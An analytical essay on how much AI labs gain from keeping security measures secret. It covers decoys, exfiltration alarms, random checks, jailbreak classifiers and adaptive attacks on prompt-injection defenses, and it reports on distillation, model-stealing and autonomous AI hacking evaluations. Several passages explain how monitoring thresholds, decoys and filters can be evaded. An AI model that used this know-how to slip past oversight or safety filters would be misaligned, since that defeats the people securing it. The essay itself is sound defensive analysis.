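RAND says that at SL3, most employees should not know which honeypots are in use or be able to look them up. The lab can still tell everyone that it uses honeypots. Suppose a network holds ten encrypted files that look alike, and only one contains the real weights. An intruder who knows that nine are fake, but not which nine, still has a 90 percent chance of opening a fake one first. If the intruder learns which file is real, that chance falls to zero.

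The locations of the decoys therefore work much like a key. The lab can choose them at random and change them after a leak, just as the owner in Swire's example could fill in old pits and dig new ones. Ten files give an intruder far fewer possibilities than a 128-bit key, but each wrong guess raises an alarm. Similarly, a bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses.

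Decoys work only if intruders can't recognize them on inspection. Many organizations use the same free honeypot programs, and researchers have published the signs that identify them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that AI attackers correctly identified 97 percent of honeypots when told what such signs mean, compared with 19 percent when not told. Such a sign reveals every decoy built the same way, even if the decoys are moved. A lab should therefore apply Kerckhoffs's principle to its decoys and have people who know exactly how they work try to pick them out.

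### Alarms for unusual behavior

A lab also needs alarms on the systems in real use. At SL3, RAND recommends software that looks for anomalies, such as a jump in the amount of data leaving, a change in traffic patterns, unusually long connections or a sudden rise in the number of connections. These alarms are meant to catch intruders, though labs use similar ones to detect customers who misuse a model.

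At SL4, RAND has the lab describe a small set of normal behaviors that it understands well, rather than describe suspicious ones, and anything outside the set raises an alert. Staff investigate each alert, then either add the behavior to the set or treat it as a breach. RAND also wants hardware to prevent anyone from editing the logs, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network.

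The one-way link loses little if the lab describes it publicly, because an intruder who knows about it still can't delete the evidence. The list of normal behaviors is more sensitive, because an intruder who has it knows what to imitate and doesn't have to risk an alert to find out. But imitation restricts what the intruder can do. If a connection normally carries only short answers to requests, an intruder who steals the weights through it has to hide them in short answers.

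### Why a threshold makes a poor key

Many alarms depend on a threshold. Suppose an alarm goes off when an account sends out more than 1GB in a day. An intruder who doesn't know the threshold might send 5GB on the first day and set off the alarm. One who knows it can send 0.9GB a day and take the 62.5GB reduced copy of the weights in ten weeks without setting off the alarm. A lab therefore has good reason not to publish its thresholds.

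An alarm threshold is a poor substitute for a key, even though the lab can change it in seconds. The lab has to set it higher than what honest users normally send, or the security team would face constant false alarms. An intruder who has watched the network for a while knows roughly what is normal and can stay within it without ever learning the threshold.

Choosing the threshold at random helps somewhat. If the lab drew a new one every morning between 0.5GB and 1GB, an intruder who knew the method could still send just under 0.5GB every day without setting off the alarm, but the theft would take about four months instead of ten weeks. An intruder who sent 0.75GB a day would have an even chance of setting off the alarm each day, and about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten days.

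An alarm that adds up what each account sends over several months would catch some slow thefts, though an intruder could split the theft among many accounts. A lab's cap on outgoing data still limits thefts that no alarm catches. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves the thresholds for monitoring staff to a separate document, which has its own page on the Task Force's website. Publishing general guidance like this probably does little harm if each lab chooses its own thresholds and keeps them secret.

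### Random checks

Software can't recognize everything suspicious, so RAND also recommends that people examine some of the traffic to and from systems that handle the weights, chosen at random or by judgment. An intruder can't predict a random choice by studying normal behavior, as they could with a threshold.

Suppose that data can leave a lab's network through 200 exits and the security team has enough people to watch 20. Every morning it draws 20 exits at random, and nobody using an exit can tell whether the team is watching it. An intruder sends data through one exit a day for ten days. On any given day, the chance of choosing an unwatched exit is 0.9. The draws are independent, so the chance of escaping notice on all ten days is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance of detection is therefore

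1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

The figure stays the same even if the intruder knows everything about the method, including the number of exits watched. But it falls to zero if the intruder knows each day's draw in advance. The table also shows what happens if the lab watches the same 20 exits every day.

| Which exits the lab watches | What the intruder knows | Chance of detection in ten days |
|---|---|---|
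| New draw every day | The method only | 65% |
| New draw every day | The method and one day's draw | 61% |
| New draw every day | The method and all ten draws | 0% |
| Same 20 every day | The method only, and uses the same exit throughout | 10% |
| Same 20 every day | Which 20 exits the lab watches | 0% |

If the lab draws a new list every day, a single leaked list lowers the chance of detection by only four percentage points, whereas a leaked fixed list lets the intruder avoid detection until the lab finds out and changes it.

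Random checks work especially well with a cap on outgoing data, because the cap makes a theft take longer. A theft that takes one day has a 10 percent chance of detection in this example, while one that takes 30 days has a 96 percent chance. These figures assume that the people watching recognize every theft they see. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance of detection over ten days falls from 65 to 40 percent.

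The lab also has to keep the draws unpredictable. People who try to choose at random tend to produce patterns, so a computer should make the draw. The inspectors should receive the list as late as possible, because an intruder could bribe one of them to reveal it.

A lab may benefit from announcing that it carries out such checks. RAND recommends telling employees that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights, to deter those who might be tempted to steal them. Employees don't need to know when or where the monitoring takes place.

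### What happens when attackers know about decoys

One experiment tested what happens when attackers hear that a network may contain decoys. Its 139 participants were professional red teamers, whom organizations pay to attack their networks as a test. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data from 123 of them. The design paper, *The Tularosa Study*, described the experiment as, to its authors' knowledge, the largest of its kind on such professionals.

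Each participant spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real computers. For about half the participants, the network also had 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real computers would, but every attempt to break into one failed. The researchers also told some participants, "There may be deception on the network." There were four groups of about 30 people, each with a different combination of decoys or no decoys and warning or no warning.

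Ferguson-Walter and colleagues measured participants' progress using their keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and self-reports. The table gives two of the results. EternalBlue was a well-known attack on Windows computers, and the researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

| Group | Successful break-ins reported per person | Alerts per person for EternalBlue attacks on real machines |
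|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

When participants faced decoys, 52 percent of their commands that named a specific address targeted a decoy. All of these participants also set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. This may be the most useful result for a lab, because its security team would have had a chance to respond in time. Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys. That participant also mistook several real machines for fakes, and wrote that the warning "really screwed with my head."

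Participants who had been warned set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those without a warning, so they were no more careful at first. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many went looking for the deception. But only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, half as many as in the group without a warning. The researchers took this as a sign that the warned group had made less progress. It could also mean that the warning helped some of them avoid the decoys, though they continued to set off other decoy alerts throughout the day.

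A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. One complained of spending most of the day going down "rabbit holes." So the experiment gives little support for a lab bluffing by announcing decoys it hasn't installed.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left out most of the nonsignificant results for lack of space. The number of participants who stole valuable files fell from 13 without decoys to 6 with them, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants had one day and faced no consequences if a defender noticed them, whereas a state agency could study a lab's network for months and would have good reason to be cautious. The warning was also vague, since it did not describe the decoys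 or say which program ran them.

The experiment therefore suggests that a lab can reveal that it uses decoys without making them useless, and that doing so may even help. It provides much less evidence about the effect of revealing how the decoys work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran deception trials with 121 organizations and 14 commercial providers, according to Woollacott's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that about 90 percent of organizations preferred not to advertise their decoys, even though the NCSC pointed to evidence that attackers become less confident when they know about them. That preference is not evidence that silence protects organizations better.

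### Decoys against AI attackers

Part of the effect in the Tularosa experiment may have come from the human attackers' confusion or frustration, so it isn't obvious that decoys would work as well against AI programs. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested them on a small simulated service that held protected records. In the first trials, the service accidentally revealed a real access key on one of its pages, and the decoys were elsewhere. The AI attacker found the key and took the records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

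Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the attacker was bound to look. A second model attacked three versions of the service 20 times each. It stole the records every time when a page revealed the real key, and never when the page was removed or offered a fake key. In 19 of the 20 sessions with the fake key, the model tried the key and the service blocked it. Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, so the decoy helped only by identifying the attacker.

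This may help explain why experts disagree about honeypots. An intruder who already has a better route can easily miss a fake copy of the weights on a forgotten server. A fake password left where intruders usually look for passwords is more likely to attract them. However, Ghifiardi's models were tiny by current standards, and the instructions in the 60 sessions told the attacker which pages to try, so stronger attackers might behave differently.

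Another of Ghifiardi's trials showed that an honest user can set off a decoy. An AI program doing legitimate work already had the correct key, but it found the fake one, used it instead and was blocked. A lab that uses AI programs for routine work should therefore expect some false alarms from its decoys. Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as blocking the program for 15 minutes.

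Defenders can use decoys to divert attackers as well as to raise an alarm. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that plans honeypots from an application's source code. Once the system has identified an attacker, it sends all of that attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In one set of experiments, the AI attackers broke into copies but never into a real target. The system has to identify attackers before they break into the real application, so an attacker who could recognize the honeypots might never be diverted.

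### The costs of hidden monitoring

At SL4, RAND recommends hiding several security and monitoring systems from most employees, not only decoys. These employees should have no access to the systems' code or to any documentation of them. This makes it harder for a malicious employee, or an outsider using an employee's account, to plan around the monitoring, but it also hides the monitoring from people who might notice if it didn't work.

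An alarm may stay silent because nobody has broken in or because it is faulty. Hidden alarms are especially likely to break unnoticed. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that a monitoring program reads a log may change the log's format, and the program then finds nothing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC trials found that badly configured decoy tools may also miss threats, create a false sense of security and even let attackers into the network, so they need constant adjustment.

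A lab can reduce this problem by testing its alarms without telling most of the staff, for example by using the outside testers to whom it shows the design and code. At SL4, RAND also recommends running software next to the weights that continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. These attempts should fail, and the lab can also check that each one sets off the right alarms. A fault may go unnoticed for most of a year if the lab tests an alarm annually, but for only a few days if it tests weekly.

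Some insiders will know about the hidden systems, because somebody has to build them, maintain them and answer the alerts. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people at SL4. Any of them could sell the details or take them to another employer. The lab could limit the damage by dividing its decoys among, say, five groups that each know only their own, so that one corrupt member could reveal only a fifth of them. It could also move the decoys whenever somebody leaves the team. Rebuilding a monitoring system would take much longer than moving decoys, so the system should still catch an intruder who knows how it works.

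Secret monitoring of employees may also break the law. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question whether the monitoring it proposes is feasible in US states with strict rules, such as California and Illinois. Employees who learn that the lab has been watching them in secret may also be less willing to report worrying behavior, and a lab needs those reports. A US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing data, cited by RAND, found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

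## Misuse filters and models reached through an interface

Labs put filters on public models to block help with dangerous projects, such as making chemical weapons. Anyone with an account can test these filters with thousands of requests, learn from each one and share the results, whereas an intruder who probes a lab's alarms risks setting one off. Swire expected secrecy to work poorly when attackers can probe a defense this way. The same access lets rivals copy a model by training on its answers, and has let researchers work out parts of a model's hidden architecture.

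### A defense without a key

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer anyway. Some labs therefore add classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a text is dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Its developers write a constitution, a plain-English list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each topic, software rewords and translates them, and the classifiers learn from the results. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, updating a danger score after every token and stopping the answer if the score passes a threshold.

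Nothing in this system is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. The attacker doesn't have the classifiers' weights and thresholds, but these are neither small nor random, and the filter's verdicts reveal information about them. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one bit is as useless as any other wrong key, so a failed guess doesn't help with the next one. But a filter tends to treat similar texts alike, so an attacker can learn from each verdict and improve on a near miss. The lab can't stop this leak entirely, because users can see whether they got an answer.

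### How machine learning took up Kerckhoffs's rule

Researchers met the same problem earlier in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these alterations by calculating the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly.

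By 2018, researchers had proposed many defenses that they claimed worked in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier's architecture, its weights and the defense. If a defense makes random choices, the attacker knows how it makes them but not how they will turn out. This is Kerckhoffs's assumption, with the outcomes of the random choices in place of the key.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defenses that a leading conference had accepted. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, which confused the usual attacks without making the classifier much more reliable. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. With those six, the classifier got at most 9 percent of the attacked images right. The other two defenses trained the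 classifier on adversarial examples, and with the better of them it still got 47 percent right.

Some of the seven made random choices, but these didn't protect the classifier as a key would, because an attacker could look for an image that fooled it on average across the possible choices.

The inventors of all nine defenses had claimed that their designs could withstand an attacker who knew everything about them, but the tests behind most of these claims were too weak. A defense can therefore depend on obscurity even when its design is public, and its inventors may not realize it. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs, one of which is that attacks work better when they ignore the classifier's internals than when they use them. More knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, so the better-informed attack must have failed for some reason other than the strength of the defense.

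### Twelve defenses for language models

Seven years later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found that designers of defenses for language models were repeating the mistake. Most tested their work on fixed lists of old attacks. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), cited Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. The researchers tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face, on 12 recent defenses. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a document or web page for the model to read.

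| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Over 95% against each |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Over 90% against three, 71% against one |
| Checks that use a secret the attacker lacks | 2 | 76% or 95% against one, depending on what the attacker knew; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task against the other |

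Earlier attacks had succeeded against some of these defenses only 1 or 2 percent of the time. One of the four filters, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary. It did no better than the three with public designs, and attacks got past it more than 90 percent of the time.

Attacks on MELON, one of the defenses, give an estimate of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions both times, something in the data it is reading must be causing them. Attacks that did not use MELON's design succeeded 76 percent of the time, and attacks that used full knowledge of it succeeded 95 percent. Hiding the design would therefore have stopped about one attack in five, which is a real benefit, but the defense would still have failed most of the time.

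Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 people collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

These results don't show that every filter is useless. The automated attacks on the four filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a lab doesn't have to reveal, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how many resources an attack required. They also thought filters were still worth having against unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic's classifiers were not among the 12, but they have undergone long, separate trials.

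### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic designs its filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a field. It does not try to block every fact, since someone making a weapon would need help with many steps. In its trials, it therefore asks testers for a method that gets answers to a whole set of questions.

For the first trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. The researchers described the system's architecture to the testers, told them which of their answers had passed, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a likely range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so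 no lab could have sold a service that used it.

Sharma and colleagues found that one tester's apparent success came from a mistake in the software around the classifier. The classifier had worked, but the software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Reviewers who had studied only the classifier's published design would have missed the mistake.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge with another version and eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50.

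*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. In the table, a high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk flaws found | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
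| One filter that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| The same, but the first check reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last system withstood about 1,736 hours of testing and needed 3.5 percent as much computation as the oldest one. The filters clearly need less computation and annoy honest users less than the 2025 prototype did. The evidence that the last system is also safer is weaker than it looks in the table. If it had as many flaws per query as the oldest system, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it were only as good as the system just before it, they would find one or none almost half the time.

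According to a footnote in the paper, testers in the bounty program found no method that beat the third system on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A lab that had relied only on the bounty program would have overestimated its filter.

Rewards have risen along with the difficulty. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for 50 hours of skilled work, and later trials paid up to $35,000. The company also hires firms to watch black markets, because testers may sell their discoveries if criminals pay more. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers sent in better reports after receiving sample questions and the grading criteria.

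### What Anthropic withholds, and the objection to it

Anthropic has published much about how its filters work. Sharma and colleagues printed a full constitution for chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues gave the formula for the final danger score, which gives 55 percent of the weight to a reading of the model's internal activity and 45 percent to a separate classifier's score. But the 2025 paper left out certain details "to preserve system security," and the public version of Anthropic's safeguards report omits information that might help attackers.

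Labs have a strong reason to withhold their classifiers' weights. An attacker who had them could practice attacks on private computers, as in Aitel's objection to Swire. Without them, the attacker has to make every attempt through the lab's service, where the lab can notice it and close the account.

Researchers object that a filter looks stronger than it is if nobody has tested it with full knowledge of the design. Nasr and colleagues point out that no test can prove a defense secure, so a failed attack is only as informative as the effort and knowledge behind it. They found that defenses with almost perfect scores on public lists of attacks were often among the easiest to break. They want labs to tell human testers about every defense in the system.

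A lab can meet the objection without publishing its weights, by showing invited testers what it hides from the public. The objection also means that customers and governments can learn little from the claim "no universal jailbreak found" unless they know who tested the filter, for how long, and what the testers knew. A lab can publish those facts without helping an attacker much.

### When secrecy buys useful time

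A lab can retrain a filter faster than most attackers can map it. In 2025 Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and an hour or two to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. To repair a flaw, the company has a language model write many variations on the reported jailbreak and trains the classifier to block them all. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from the first trial, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also made the filter refuse more harmless questions, with wrongful refusals on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

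Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a flaw in one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days.

A simple model helps to test whether secrecy can deliver this. Suppose that after each repair, attackers take T days to find and publish a new bypass, and the lab then takes R days to fix it. The share of time when a bypass is available is

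R / (R + T).

The table compares a public filter that attackers can break in nine days with a secret one that takes them twice as long.

| Time to repair | Bypass available if attackers need 9 days | Bypass available if attackers need 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 5% |
| 10 days | 53% | 36% |
| 90 days | 91% | 83% |

Secrecy halves the exposure if the lab repairs its filter within a day. If repairs take three months, secrecy hardly matters, and the lab needs a better design. Secrecy may also slow repairs, because a lab depends partly on outsiders to report bypasses. If hiding the filter doubles the time attackers need to find a bypass from nine days to 18, but also doubles the repair time from one day to two, the lab is exposed 10 percent of the time, the same as without secrecy.

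The lab can't begin the repair until it learns of the bypass. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak and keep it private for long, because bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online would probably find it too. That is plausible for a bypass that many people could discover, but less so for one that takes rare skill. Some experts have already beaten a filter that paid testers had not fully defeated in hundreds of thousands of queries.

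Retraining also differs from changing a key because a retrained filter may keep many of its old blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on the same data tended to make the same mistakes. A check on the model's internal activity made mistakes that were more independent of theirs, so adding it helped. A lab that wants to surprise attackers should therefore occasionally change the kind of filter it uses, as well as the training examples.

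Some customers' login credentials serve as ordinary keys in this system. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the filters when their work requires it, and an attacker who stole one of their credentials could use the unfiltered model. The lab can cancel a stolen credential in minutes, so it pays outside firms to look for leaked ones.

### Customers who copy the model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also distill a lab's model by opening accounts and asking it questions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account,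 so a per-account usage limit would have stopped the copying only if it was low enough to bother many honest customers.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in their joint advisory on distillation (2026). The public advisory lists signs that labs should look for, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, or personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Distillers can read the list too, but to avoid these signs they have to start slowly and spread their requests over more accounts, which takes more time and money. The exact thresholds are more sensitive, as with a lab's internal alarms.

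The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Much like a decoy, this depends on secrecy, because a distiller who can recognize the altered answers will throw them out. The agencies report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Announcing the general practice probably does little harm and may make distillers distrust good data. The main risk is that honest customers whom the lab suspects by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

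Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Labs usually hide this text or show only a summary. The Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) gives Anthropic's own finding that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8 percent.

OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning, but in July somebody began to extract it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. The strength of the cipher didn't matter, because the model could read the reasoning and the operators could talk to the model. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson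 (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. In October, researchers at Xint reported another flaw in OpenAI's system, which had let them move reasoning from one model to another, according to Townsend (2026) in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*.

Anthropic described its countermeasures publicly in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Based on early evidence, it estimated that the data harvested by distillers had dropped by around 90 to 99 percent. This estimate presumably covers only the distillers Anthropic recognized, so the true drop could be smaller. Anthropic said it published the methods to show other companies that defense is feasible, since distillers will otherwise move to less protected models.

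Most of these countermeasures should still work once they are public. Newly opened developer accounts can no longer edit the conversation history with Claude's latest models, which closes one route to the models' reasoning even for distillers who know the rule. A two-stage classifier blocks extraction attempts, with fewer than one false alarm in a thousand. Distillers can probe this classifier, but since September 24 Anthropic has charged them for blocked requests and tightened the limits on accounts that keep trying. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Charging for failed attempts makes it more expensive to learn from them, and works better if distillers know about it in advance.

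### Measuring a model from outside

Labs also hide the architecture of their models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. Architecture is an asset the lab is protecting, so Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish it. However, a lab may not be able to hide it from paying customers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured one part of it. A language model's last step turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The number h is the hidden dimension, or width, and gives a rough idea of the model's total size. If g is the list of internal numbers and W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns, then

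scores = W · g.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores therefore comes from a much shorter list of numbers. If the width were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, however many questions anyone asked. An outsider can learn the width by collecting many lists of scores and counting how many are independent.

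With OpenAI's permission, the researchers measured the widths of its ada and babbage models, which were 1,024 and 2,048, for about $1 and $2. For $4 and $12, they also recovered all of W for these two models, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in how to label the internal numbers. Measuring the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5.

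The attack relied on optional features of the interface that revealed or adjusted token scores. OpenAI and Google restricted these features before publication, a defense that works even when attackers know about it. Carlini and colleagues also considered setting a query limit just below the model's true width, but anyone who found the limit would learn the width. Another defense they considered, adding fake dimensions to make the model look wider, depends on secrecy because an attacker who knew about it would treat the measured width as only an upper bound.

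Another research group independently found the same flaw at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues took this as a reason to publish, because criminals or rivals could have found it too. The labs lost little, since the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract a deeper one.

Later work has gone only a little further. By November 2024, researchers had also extracted models' hidden prompts and the rules for selecting each next token, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024). In June 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) described a way that might detect a narrow layer just beneath the last one, which would reveal another fact about the architecture but not the deeper layer's weights. A rival who wants a model's abilities still gets much more from training on its answers than from these attacks.

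## What AI attackers do to the value of a hidden design

Hiding a design protects a lab only while the design is hard to learn. Until recently, attackers needed scarce experts to map an unfamiliar network or work out what a closed program does. AI models can now do much of this work in hours, so secrecy now protects less, but defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

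### A network the models had to learn

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can hack. The hardest network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC helped review its security. AISI had planted a weak route in some earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

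On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every run that finished, while an older model never succeeded.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

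GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). RAND's $10,000 budget for an SL2 attack would pay for about 60 attempts at the median cost.

The models had to learn the network's design as they went. Each began on a computer that could reach the network, but without login credentials for it (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI gave them only a goal, which was to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier tests.

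The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded to them. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. Although experts had reviewed Zero Energy's security, a setup error let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will test attacks starting inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

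The result is only partial evidence about secrecy, because the network's parts were not secret. The network ran on Windows, and the models had probably learned how such networks work from public documents. A lab's home-built controls would be less familiar to them.

The lack of defenders also matters, because in a lab's own network each experiment an intruder runs could set off an alarm or touch a decoy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the tests of finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 85 percent. In tests of evasion, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. If that pattern holds, AI has so far reduced the value of a hidden network layout more than the value of hidden alarms. The evaluation also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so AISI's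 result may not carry over to the best-defended systems.

### Reading a program without its source code

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a computer. A company that keeps its software closed usually gives customers only the compiled program, which lacks most of the names and structure that help people understand the code. Specialists can work backwards from it, but this reverse engineering used to be slow.

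*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's model searched closed-source software for vulnerabilities. The model first wrote plausible source code for a compiled program. The researchers then gave it this code and the original program, and asked it to find vulnerabilities and check them against the original. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some in smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phone. The researchers couldn't publish the details because the vendors had not yet repaired the flaws.

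Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested AI programs on 20 Windows components without providing the source code. The components had 379 functions that an outside program could call, and 64 of these were vulnerable to a type of memory error.

| Tool | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Best earlier automatic analyzer | 35 at most |
| The researchers' AI program with a small model, Haiku 4.5 | 42 |
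| Anthropic's Claude Code, with Opus 4.6 | 49 |
| OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 61 |
| The researchers' AI program with GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 | 64 |

The best program averaged 14 or 35 minutes per component, depending on the model. With Opus 4.6, it proved that the flaw was real by crashing the target in 27 of 40 cases, while the two commercial tools with their basic equipment managed none. Over the whole project, Lee and colleagues found 39 previously unknown flaws, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards.

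Lee and colleagues compiled the list of 64 partly from what the AI programs had found, so a perfect score doesn't mean that no flaws remained. They also counted only the best of three runs for each component. The AI programs were helped by debugging information that Microsoft publishes, which includes the names of many functions and which a more secretive company could withhold. But labs have since released much stronger models.

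AI can also help reverse engineer the closed programs that AI labs distribute. In July, the company bem (2026) published an AI-assisted reverse engineering of Anthropic's command-line program, which customers install on their own computers.

In all these cases, the researchers had a copy of the program. An attacker has to steal the software that guards a lab's model weights before studying it this way, but AI makes such a theft more useful. A thief who took only compiled programs might once have needed months to understand them, but could now have a readable version within days.

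### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish measures that make an attack tedious from those that make it impossible without some further secret or flaw. They expect the first kind to become considerably weaker, because models run in large numbers can work through tedious steps quickly.

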